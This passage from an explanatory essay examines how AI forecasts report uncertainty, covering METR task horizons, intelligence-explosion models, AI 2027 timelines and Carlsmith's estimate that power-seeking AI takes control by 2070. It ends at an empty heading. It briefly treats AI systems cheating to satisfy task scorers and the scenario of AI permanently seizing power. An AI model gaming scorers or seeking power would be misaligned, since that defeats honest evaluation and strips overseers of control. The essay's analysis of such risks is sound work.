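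An evaluator can count an attempt that involves cheating as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success. The horizon will normally rise in that order, but the three results measure different things. Counting cheating as failure gives the length of task that the system completes legitimately half the time, which is what an employer would want to know. Counting it as success gives the length of task on which the system satisfies the scorer half the time, whether or not it cheats. This might interest someone designing a test, but it is a poor measure of how much human work the system can replace.

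Leaving out the attempts in which the system cheated also changes what is measured, to how often the system succeeds when it does not cheat. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts will be the ones that were going well, and the horizon will overstate what it can do legitimately.

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, a far larger gap than any in the table for Opus 4.6. Averaging the three values would make no sense because they estimate different quantities. The two higher values are also weak measurements because both are well above the length of METR's longest task, and METR warns that anything above 16 hours is unreliable with that task suite.

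### Three growth rates from one table

Many people care less about one system's horizon than about how fast horizons are growing, and some forecasts extrapolate the trend. In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods in one table, using its enlarged task suite, Time Horizon 1.1:

| Systems included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 3.6 times |
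| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 17 times |

The last column is 2^(365/doubling time in days). In a year, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 44 hours at the slowest rate and about 206 hours, more than a working month, at the fastest. The 196-day figure also relies on older measurements of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest on the new suite.

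The table predates the March correction, but the correction probably changed these rates only slightly. If horizons double every 89 days for two years and the correction then lowers the final value by 20%, it removes about a third of one doubling out of eight, and the doubling time rises to about 93 days. A 40% reduction would raise it to about 98 days. By comparison, moving the start of the period from 2024 to 2019 more than doubles the doubling time.

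The main question is therefore the same as the town council's, whether the trend has been steady or changed recently. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of AI ability, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can easily check answers in both fields, and AI companies have focused their training on these fields. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

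One unusual system can also make the trend appear to bend suddenly. Lee notes that Opus 4.6's published horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. That implies a horizon of about 6 hours for GPT-5.2. If Opus 4.6's horizon is instead 7 hours 11 minutes, and leaving out the public tasks changes GPT-5.2's horizon as little as it changes most systems', the increase is only about 20%.

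A doubling time is hard to interpret without the period it covers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart, but the original figure was about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The time horizon grows eightfold in a year if it doubles every four months, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven.

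### Could bad human times produce the trend?

Nathan Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the data on how long humans take are so poor that the chart supports almost no conclusion. METR recruited its testers largely through its staff's professional networks and, by his estimate, timed only about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest, so most had little reason to hurry. When METR tested some problems from its own software, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the paid testers. Witkin also found that about a third of the task families he could identify had public solutions.

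METR's later results answer part of this. Leaving out the public tasks makes little difference for most systems, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the trend. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times, the intervals widened by only 14%, whereas Witkin had predicted that including it would give METR enormous margins of error. Systematic errors matter more, because one as large as the typical difference in speed between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

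METR accepts that its times probably overstate how long an expert would take. The usual defence is that an error affecting every task equally moves the whole trend line up or down but leaves its slope unchanged. Witkin replies that the error may grow with task length, because an expert has little room to be faster on very short tasks but might finish a long one in a fraction of the time. Long tasks would then be shorter than METR estimates, and progress would be slower than it appears.

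METR's author thinks this would not change the doubling time much, because the longest tasks take roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. A calculation supports him over the long run. A 10,000-fold increase is about 13.3 doublings. If the shortest times are right and the longest are five times too high, 2.3 of those doublings are not real, so the doubling time rises from 196 days to about 237, and annual growth falls from a factor of 3.6 to 2.9.

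Estimates of recent growth are less secure. Suppose that horizons have grown from 4 minutes to 4 hours, or about 5.9 doublings, and that all of the same fivefold error built up over that period. Then only 3.6 of those doublings are real. The doubling time rises from 89 days to about 147, and growth falls from 17-fold to about 5.6-fold a year. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised a similar concern. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a systematic error in the estimated times could distort the measured acceleration of progress in 2025.

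In ErnestScribbler's refits, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether better testers had attempted the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data. If better testers did attempt the harder tasks, the measured lengths of the long tasks would be too short and true growth would be faster than the chart shows, which is the opposite of what Witkin suggested.

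The measured horizon has risen under all of these assumptions. By Lee's figures, it rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a 1,440-fold increase. With the lowest value in the table, 5 hours 20 minutes, the increase is 640-fold. Errors in the human times could explain the whole 1,440-fold increase only if the times for long tasks were 1,440 times too high compared with those for short ones. The largest gap that Witkin cites is a factor of 18.

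### METR's longer tasks

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, the update added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, which lies between the two faster rates in METR's January table.

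Longer tasks address the main weakness in the Opus 4.6 estimate, because even strong systems fail some of them. But it is harder to measure how long they take humans. If METR has to rely more on researchers' estimates of those times, it will replace some of the uncertainty about the curve with uncertainty about the task lengths.

AI systems were less impressive on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

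### Why real work gives shorter horizons

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the chart with records of AI use inside companies. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes for research work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the gap arises because company staff know their own projects and finish tasks faster than METR's testers would, but Naam estimates that this accounts for at most a tenfold difference.

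He also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon is growing much more slowly than METR's trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) seems to point the other way. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's curve can roughly reconcile the two. Placing each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and solving for h and β gives:

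| Horizon implied by OpenAI's success rates | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 51 min | about 2 h 13 min |
| 80% | about 13 min | about 16 min |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changes, because the slope falls from 1.0 to about 0.66. Naam and OpenAI can therefore both be right about the same company. But the 80% values come from extending the curve far below two hours, where this calculation has no data, and the mix of tasks may have changed between March and October. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is also partly luck, since his figure includes adjustments that this calculation leaves out.

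## Do models of AI research predict runaway progress?

Some of the tasks in METR's suite are pieces of AI research, and a system that can do them can help build its successor. If the successor is better at research, it can help build a better one still. Progress might then keep accelerating even if nobody hired more people or bought more chips. Researchers call this a software-only *intelligence explosion*. The main argument against it is that testing ideas takes computing power, or *compute*. A million extra researchers sharing the same computers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

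Whether a shortage of compute would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how far research labour can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives two estimates of this, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold that determines whether compute would stop an explosion.

### Why an elasticity of 1 is the dividing line

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how readily companies swap one input for another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more compute per worker. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

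Suppose compute stays fixed at one unit while research labour grows from one unit to a million. In the standard formula, with equal weights on the two inputs, total research effort rises from 1 to about 250,000 if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, it never reaches 2, however much labour is added.

Whitfill and Wu put this effort into an equation for the quality of AI algorithms, A:

*rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ*

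Here θ is a constant. λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, while φ measures whether past progress makes new progress easier or harder. Once AI systems can do the research, better algorithms also increase research labour, because more copies can run on the same chips. With compute fixed, the condition for runaway growth is then:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for runaway growth |
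|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − compute's weight) × λ > 1 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

With φ at 0.3 and λ at 0.8, for example, progress runs away if σ is above 1 but not if it is below 1. Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 fairly implausible, because even a fixed number of human researchers would then produce an explosion. An explosion is therefore unlikely if the elasticity σ is below 1, and possible but not guaranteed if it is above 1.

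### 2.58 or −0.10

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 firm-years, each being one company's figures for one year. Their first specification is a straight line:

*log(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)*

They had no direct figures for research compute, so they worked from estimates of the compute that each company used to train its models. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they assumed the same ratio for every company in every year.

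The first specification gives an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour and compute look like strong substitutes. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. The relevant measure of compute is then the number of such experiments a company can run, so Whitfill and Wu add training compute to the equation. The estimate drops to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). In theory the elasticity cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

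Both specifications start from the fact that wages made up a falling share of the companies' spending. Compute was getting much cheaper relative to wages, so in the first specification the companies were moving towards the cheaper input, as they would if compute and labour were substitutes. But a frontier-sized experiment was getting more expensive. If the price of compute halves while the largest model needs ten times as much of it, one experiment costs five times as much. In the second specification, the companies were spending a growing share on the input whose price was rising, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

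Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two. The first has better data, but if it were right, adding training compute should not have changed the estimate. They warn in a footnote that the second could be badly wrong, because a constant ratio of one third implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The problem is larger than the footnote suggests, because research compute on the left of the equation is just training compute on the right divided by three. The estimate of σ would be exactly the same if the left side contained only staff numbers, so the −0.10 provides no separate evidence about research compute.

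They also tried other samples and another way of calculating the price of compute:

| Version in Whitfill and Wu | σ, compute as the input | σ, frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Price of compute calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

According to the text, the results are qualitatively similar in every case, with substitutes in the first column and complements in the second. The last row contradicts this, because its first-column estimate is 0.89, and a value below 1 indicates complements. With a standard error of 0.10, the true value could easily be 1 or slightly more, but the estimate does not show that labour and compute are substitutes. Gao and Xiao found similar assurances in management papers that failed when their agents tested them.

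The simple average of the two main estimates is 1.24, but neither specification supports a value near that, and a weighted average falls below 1 if the first specification gets less than 41% of the weight. Someone who saw only the simple average would conclude that labour and compute are mild substitutes and that a shortage of compute wouldn't prevent an explosion. The two elasticities also describe different inputs, compute in one case and experiments in the other, so they can be compared only by what they predict when labour grows and compute does not. Research effort then grows without limit in the first specification but hits a ceiling in the second.

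Whitfill and Wu avoid this mistake. They give both results in the abstract and call them divergent, so even someone who reads only the abstract knows that the answer depends on the specification. The sentence about robustness is the weak point in their disclosure.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, treat the earlier estimates as inconclusive and ask the narrower question of whether AI already contributes enough to its own development for progress to accelerate with no growth in staff or compute. They call this a *self-sustaining acceleration*. It may be brief, because the feedback loop can weaken if research runs short of compute or other inputs.

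In their model, the strength of the loop is the product of three numbers, and it has to exceed 1:

*return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1*

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the return is log 3 ÷ log 3 = 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses benchmark results to place AI models on a single scale. They estimate the effect of algorithms on the ECI at 6.5, so the loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point makes research at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

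There is almost no direct evidence on that last quantity, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation. Anthropic's engineers reported that its AI systems made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any productivity gain. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so 9% is a generous estimate, and it is still below 15%.

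The threshold itself depends on how fast algorithms are improving. Besides the threefold figure, they list estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole process of building a model. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Combining these figures gives:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Gain needed per ECI point | Enough if AI makes research 4 times as productive (9% a point)? | Enough if 2 times (4% a point)? |
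|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (used in the paper) | 15% | No | No |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | No | No |
| 10-fold | 7% | Yes | No |

If the fourfold gain is taken at face value, the answer changes at about a sevenfold improvement a year. Faster growth in research inputs would work in the opposite direction by lowering the return to research. Such growth is plausible, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

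The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each point would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing, so their result is weak evidence about how large it will be next year.

Cunningham and colleagues disclose their uncertainty well in general terms. They call the result a back-of-the-envelope calculation in the abstract, and they list the rival estimates and the data that would improve them. For example, AI companies could ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But the calculation uses only the threefold estimate, so readers have to work out for themselves whether the tenfold estimate would reverse the conclusion.

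### Efficiency, capability and 49% of draws

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) considers where progress would lead as AI takes over nearly all research tasks. Its model separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. In this model, an intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still have to do limit the pace of research. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed stock of chips over more and more tasks.

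Tadepalli calculates one return for efficiency and another for capability, each of which must exceed 1 for runaway progress. The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research staff. With both rates in logarithmic units, this is 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07. The capability return is 3.45, calculated from METR's 131-day doubling time, the share of that growth due to better software, and an estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks.

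Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times. In 49% of the draws, both returns exceeded 1. This figure is the share of draws from distributions that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, and Tadepalli states that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

The rate of efficiency progress matters most, with a first-order Sobol index of 45%. Tadepalli combined four estimates of it, giving half the weight to one based on the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score and a sixth to each of the others. Other choices would put the efficiency return on either side of 1:

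| Choice | Efficiency return |
|---|---|
| Tadepalli's baseline | 1.07 |
| Equal weights on the four estimates | 0.92 |
| Lowest estimate left out | 1.26 |
| Price-based estimate only | 1.36 |
| Baseline, with experimental compute counted as a research input | 0.80 |

The lowest of the four estimates is 0.09 a year, while the others lie between 0.92 and 1.17. Tadepalli's simulation hardly allows for this disagreement, because its spread is an average of the margins of error within the four sources and leaves out the differences between them. As a result, the stated range for efficiency progress, 0.42 to 2.02, excludes the lowest estimate. The two burglary intervals have the same omission.

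The capability return is more robust, but it can also fall below 1. Using a lower estimate of how quickly long tasks become rare reduces it from 3.45 to about 1.4, and assuming that research tasks cannot substitute for each other at all has the same effect. Making both changes reduces it to about 0.5, which someone who tested one assumption at a time would miss.

The elasticity of substitution, which determined the result for Whitfill and Wu, accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's model. This is not evidence that compute bottlenecks are unimportant, because Tadepalli's elasticity is between research tasks, it never exceeds 0.83 in the simulation, and the model omits experimental compute. Tadepalli acknowledges this omission and calls experimental compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

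Tadepalli's result also seems to make an explosion more likely than Cunningham and colleagues' result does, although both start from a ratio of about 1 between progress and research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues reduce the strength of the loop to about 0.56 to account for AI's present contribution to research. Tadepalli considers the limit in which AI does nearly all the work, so this reduction doesn't apply. A loop could therefore be too weak to cause an explosion today but strong enough later.

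Tadepalli reports the dependence on inputs more fully than the other two papers do, with ranges, sources and Sobol indices for all six inputs. But these cover only the uncertainty within one model. The 49% appears in the abstract, while the warning that it is not a probability comes much later. Tadepalli's "more robust finding", that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, holds in 80% of the draws, and it too depends on assuming that experimental compute is not the bottleneck.

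### How AI 2027 turned a trend into a date

None of these models gives a date. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The story was supported by a forecast of when AI companies would have a *superhuman coder*, an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

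The simpler of the project's two methods extended METR's trend. It started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster then chose the horizon at which an AI system would count as a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of human work and Eli Lifland chose 10 years. The forecasters gave similar weight to an "exponential" curve, with a constant doubling time, and a "superexponential" one, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. With a working year of 2,000 hours, the central values give these waiting times:

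| Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

The choice between Jurkovic's and Lifland's thresholds changes the wait by 28 months if every doubling takes the same time, but by only 8 months if each doubling is faster than the last, because the curve then reaches infinity after 45 months whatever the threshold. The model then added time for the coder to become cheap and fast, and shortened the whole wait on the assumption that AI would increasingly speed up research.

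In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). One objection was that the shape of the curve largely determined the date. The starting horizon hardly mattered. When a Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave a median date of 2035 and a most likely date in mid-2026. Yet the project had fixed the 10% reduction, one of the most influential numbers in the model, while varying other inputs at random.

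The second objection was that the project applied the speed-up from AI research to every curve, so even the "exponential" version, which readers might take for a steady trend, accelerated. titotal also fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. They fitted almost equally well, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

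The project publicised the forecast with a graph that did not come from the model, so readers who checked new AI systems against its curve were not testing the model. According to the graph's caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the graph was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast.

The project's preferred method was more complicated and began with a benchmark of AI research skill called RE-Bench. The write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the code used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland told titotal that the fitted curve had "informed" those dates. Even so, a reader of the write-up could easily have thought the dates were calculated from the data.

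### The reply and the later dates

The project published a full answer in December 2025, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. After corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few smaller improvements, the time-horizon method gave the following results with Lifland's inputs:

| | Original model | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for a superhuman coder | August 2027 | November 2029 |
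| Probability by the end of 2027 | about 55% | about 30% |

The median moved by 27 months. Fixing a bug in the research speed-up accounted for about 9 of those months. The bug had also made the model imply that past research was implausibly slow.

The project agreed that many curves fit the data, but it now thinks superexponential growth deserved more than its original 45% weight. One argument is that an AI system better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. Another is that very long tasks mostly require the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two.

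Both arguments give some reason to expect a curve that bends upwards, but neither shows that each doubling should take 10% less time, or that the bend will come before 2030. titotal doubts that the second argument applies to AI systems, since they learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. The project's claim is about how horizons grow with *effective compute*, which combines chips and better algorithms. If growth in effective compute slowed, the predicted dates would be later even if the claim were true.

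The project defends publishing an imperfect model by arguing that people have to plan for the future anyway, and that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is a good reason to publish the model, but not to leave its most influential number fixed. Publishing the code let outsiders find the mistakes, and the project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for their help. The reply then gave the old date, the new date and the effect of the main bug, as a good change log should.

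AI 2027's headline was less careful. According to titotal, nobody behind AI 2027 considered 2027 the median year for a singularity, but most readers will remember the year in the title. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026), Lifland explained that the group wrote the story because it had found no good scenarios that followed events all the way through. A story needs particular dates for its events, and 2027 can be a reasonable choice without being the most likely one. The forecast behind the story needed its own headline, such as "Our time-horizon model gives a median of late 2029, and the date depends heavily on whether each doubling takes less time than the last."

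The reply also announced a new model whose dates would be later overall than the original's, even though the project now gives more weight to superexponential growth. Someone comparing only the two medians could easily think the project had become less confident in that growth. To prevent this, the project would need to run the old model with the new data and the new model with the old data, and publish both resulting dates next to the new forecast.

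## How should probabilities of AI catastrophe and misuse be reported?

A probability of catastrophe is much harder to check than a near-term date. If someone predicts a superhuman coder in late 2029, readers will know within a few years whether the forecast was close. But an estimate of a 5% chance of disaster by 2070 could be right whether or not the disaster happens, because the period happens only once and nobody can count how often it ends in disaster. Readers have to judge such an estimate mostly by how its author reached it.

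### Six probabilities multiplied together

A common method is to split the path to disaster into steps and multiply their probabilities. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for the risk that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, which later commissioned forecasts of the same steps from a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records on shorter-range questions. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

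| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
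| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, which destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities is sensitive to small changes that all go the same way. Raising each of the first five by 10 percentage points gives 12%, while lowering each by 10 points gives 1.8%, a nearly sevenfold difference. Yet few people could say with confidence whether the third step deserves 30%, 40% or 50%.

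The error in the final probability depends heavily on whether the errors in the steps go the same way. Suppose each of the five probabilities is typically wrong by a factor of 1.25. If the errors are independent, some cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6. If the author is too pessimistic by that factor at every step, the product is about three times too high. A simulation that draws each probability separately will therefore give too narrow a range for an author with a consistent bias. Carlsmith got results from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the steps. Sampling from distributions narrowed the range a little, but he warns that it missed some of the correlations.

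That range is in a footnote, while the abstract gives only "~5%". The footnote also says that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. The announcement gave no new values for the six steps, so readers could not tell which had changed. A better headline for the original report would have been "My estimate is about 5%, and values I find plausible for the six steps give anything from 1% to 40%."

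Reporting a break-even value can make the estimate more useful. Suppose a minister would act on any risk above 1%. If the other five steps stayed the same, the fifth probability would have to fall from 40% to below 8% before she decided not to act. The superforecasters put it at 5%, so she should focus on the arguments about that step.

### Do long chains make the answer too low?

Carlsmith lists three ways a long chain of steps can mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and so give the later ones too low a probability. They may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so every extra step lowers the product. The disaster may also happen by a route that skips a step. Someone who gives every step 50% gets 12.5% from a chain of three and 1.6% from a chain of six, even if both describe the same event.

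Estimates from people who assessed the report show signs of this effect. The superforecasters' median for the whole scenario was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the steps. This comparison is rough because the product of medians need not equal the median of the products. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the report's reviewers, is a clearer case. His six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

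Nate Soares made the strongest criticism on this point in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He gave the steps in a three-step version of the argument probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, for a risk of 77%, and thought even that was probably too low. Carlsmith had already given the same three steps 65%, 35% and 20%, which still makes the risk about 5%. So the number of steps explains little of the gap between their estimates. They disagree about how hard it is to make AI systems safe and how well people would respond to early failures. But Carlsmith's three-step estimate is a weak check on his six-step one, because he admits that he had become used to thinking in terms of the six steps.

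He also replies that some events really depend on many things going a certain way. In his exchange with Soares, he gives the example of predicting that someone will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Treating this as a single step would hide how unlikely it is.

Soares suggests also writing out what has to go right for humanity to survive, which lets an analyst check whether the probabilities are consistent. Suppose an analyst says that catastrophe requires three things, each with a probability of 50%, and that survival also requires three things, each at 50%. Multiplying gives 12.5% for each outcome, or 25% in total. But one of the two outcomes must happen, so the total should be 100%. Either at least one list includes steps that aren't necessary, or the probabilities are too low.

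### The chance that the argument is wrong

A probability calculated from an argument holds only if the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full risk as:

*P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)*

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. The first term is the published estimate, weighted by the probability that the argument behind it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is unsound, weighted by the probability that it is unsound. This resembles averaging two models, except that nobody has written down the second one.

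In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times larger than the report's estimate. The first row below shows this case. The others apply the formula to estimates of AI risk, with invented values for the two unknowns:

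| Published estimate | Chance the argument is unsound | Risk if it is unsound | Overall risk | Share from the second term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | About one in a million | 99.9% |
| 0.00002% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% | Nearly all |
| 5% | 20% | 15% | 7% | 43% |
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 4.2% | 5% |

The 0.00002% estimate comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, who reviewed Carlsmith's report. A reader who thinks Thorstad is almost certainly right, but leaves a 1% chance that Carlsmith's 5% is correct instead, should put the risk 2,500 times higher than Thorstad does. Allowing for error changes Carlsmith's own estimate much less, and can raise or lower it. When a published probability is tiny, almost any other value is higher, which is how Ord and colleagues answer the objection that uncertainty could just as easily lower a risk.

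Even careful arguments are sometimes flawed. After adjusting for how closely journals check their papers, one study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher. Ord and colleagues also examine a safety study for an American particle collider, the RHIC, which estimated the yearly risk of destroying the Earth at less than two in a billion. The study's argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

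The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a gap in the safety argument. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. After correcting for this, the researchers put the risk below one in a trillion a year. A flawed argument for safety therefore doesn't mean that the danger is large. But the whole risk estimate can depend on the probability of catastrophe if the argument is wrong, and Ord and colleagues accept that nobody knows how to estimate that probability.

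One recommendation is to support an estimate with several independent arguments. If three arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, there is only a 0.1% chance that all three are wrong. Arguments about AI are seldom independent, because most depend on the same few assumptions about how AI systems will behave and how governments will react.

### What a median conceals

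Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report published their own overall probabilities, which ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002% to Soares's 77% or more. There is no neutral way to combine them. The ordinary average is 17%, the median is just under 3%, and the geometric mean is about 1%. The average mostly reflects the three people who gave 30% or more, and two estimates below about 0.001% pull the geometric mean down. Reporting only one of these figures therefore involves a choice that can change the answer about 17-fold.

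Matching estimates can also mislead, because they don't show how each forecaster would respond to new evidence. Two of the reviewers arrived at 2%. The philosopher David Wallace gave a 10% chance that the relevant AI systems would be possible by 2070, but a 95% chance of trillion-dollar damage if the earlier steps happened. An anonymous software engineer gave 90% and 10% for the same two steps. If such systems arrived in 2035, Wallace would have to raise his estimate about tenfold, while the engineer's would hardly change.

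The best-known attempt to collect such probabilities is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Superforecasters and specialists estimated various risks and tried to change each other's minds. These are their median probabilities that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
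|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Specialists' figure ÷ superforecasters' | 35 | 7 | 6 |
| Difference in percentage points | 0.3 | 4.3 | 9.9 |

The two groups disagree more about the near future when disagreement is measured by the ratio of their probabilities, but more about the distant future when it is measured by the difference. The difference is more relevant to a decision that weighs expected deaths against costs.

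Each group has a plausible weakness. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, which is limited evidence that they can forecast as far ahead as 2100. Specialists may have entered the field because they were already worried, as Carlsmith says he and most of the people he discusses AI risk with did. *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the gap between the groups strange. It also compares their figures for human extinction by 2100 with Toby Ord's estimate of 16%, which it describes as 16 times the superforecasters' figure. But Ord's estimate was for existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, which includes disasters that leave people alive without a worthwhile future. Part of the 16-fold gap therefore comes from comparing different quantities.

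The institute later brought together a group who were concerned about AI and a group who were sceptical, to find out which evidence would change their minds. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group cared most about whether AI safety research succeeds, and the sceptics about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. Progress in many AI abilities and near-term economic effects mattered little to either group. The groups disagreed less when they considered longer periods. A report that gives a median from such a panel should also give the spread, how the organisers chose the participants, and the evidence that would change each side's estimate.

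### A trial that points both ways

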